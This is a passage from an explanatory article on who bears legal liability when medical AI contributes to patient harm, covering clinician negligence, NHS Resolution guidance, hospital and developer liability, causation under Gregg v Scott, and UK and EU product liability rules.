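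A doctor could also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use a system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. But a system's better average score doesn't mean a doctor must obey it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that such duties should arise only after an institution has validated the system and doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it. This seems right, because an average may not describe a particular patient.

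Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that a clinician who consults a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a decision, and tells hospitals to ensure that a recommendation is "interpretable by the clinician". Taken literally, the interpretability requirement would rule out many of the most accurate systems. Checking every result can also make decisions worse when the system is very accurate, so following advice that protects a hospital in court may not protect its patients.

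### Suing the hospital or the developer

An injured patient in England will usually do better to sue the hospital. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty of care, which means it remains responsible for proper care even when it leaves part of the work to someone else. It can't escape liability for a diagnostic tool's defect by blaming the developer. It can try to recover some of the money from the developer afterwards, as Mills & Reeve note, but the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that AI companies sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility by contract.

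The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm. When cancer is diagnosed late, even a patient who was badly treated can lose on this point. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's delay reduced a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He lost because he probably would not have survived long-term even with prompt treatment. The same rule would apply if an AI system had caused the delay. Causation is also harder to prove with software. The patient has to show what would have happened if the system had been used properly, but a language model may give a different answer when someone repeats the question, and the company may have replaced the version the doctor used. NHS Resolution therefore wants hospitals to record which version was in use at any time. If a hospital or company has failed to keep such records, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*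 argues that courts may draw conclusions against it, so that opacity doesn't help the defence.

Sometimes the output will be wrong even though the developer tested the system properly, the hospital trained its staff, and the doctor relied on it reasonably. A negligence claim would then probably fail. The patient could claim under product liability law, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, but Britain's law dates from 1987 and covers mainly physical goods. The law firm Clyde & Co thinks that an X-ray machine with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot might not. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, is reviewing the definition of a product.

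The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software and AI systems. According to the Medical Protection Society, developers can't use contracts to exclude their liability under the directive, and they may be liable for unsafe updates. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when it is at least probable. The society wants Britain to adopt similar rules.

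Such a law still leaves open what counts as a defect. If a company honestly discloses that its screening system misses 13% of cases, one missed case doesn't show that the system is defective, because it may be working as described. New Zealand avoids part of this problem by compensating people for treatment injuries from a public fund, without requiring proof of fault. This makes it easier for patients to get help, but developers have less financial reason to make their products safer if their contributions to the fund don't depend on the harm those products do.

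The taskforce's view, as summarised in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, is that a developer is more likely to be liable for harm the more its system does without human input. For now, most medical systems advise a clinician, and NHS Resolution expects claims to be far more likely against the NHS body that treated the patient than against the developer. It describes AI as "relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks hospitals to report potential claims early, but gives no figures for claims so far. The Medical Protection Society warns that the number of claims may not be clear for years, because patients often discover an injury long after the decision that caused it.
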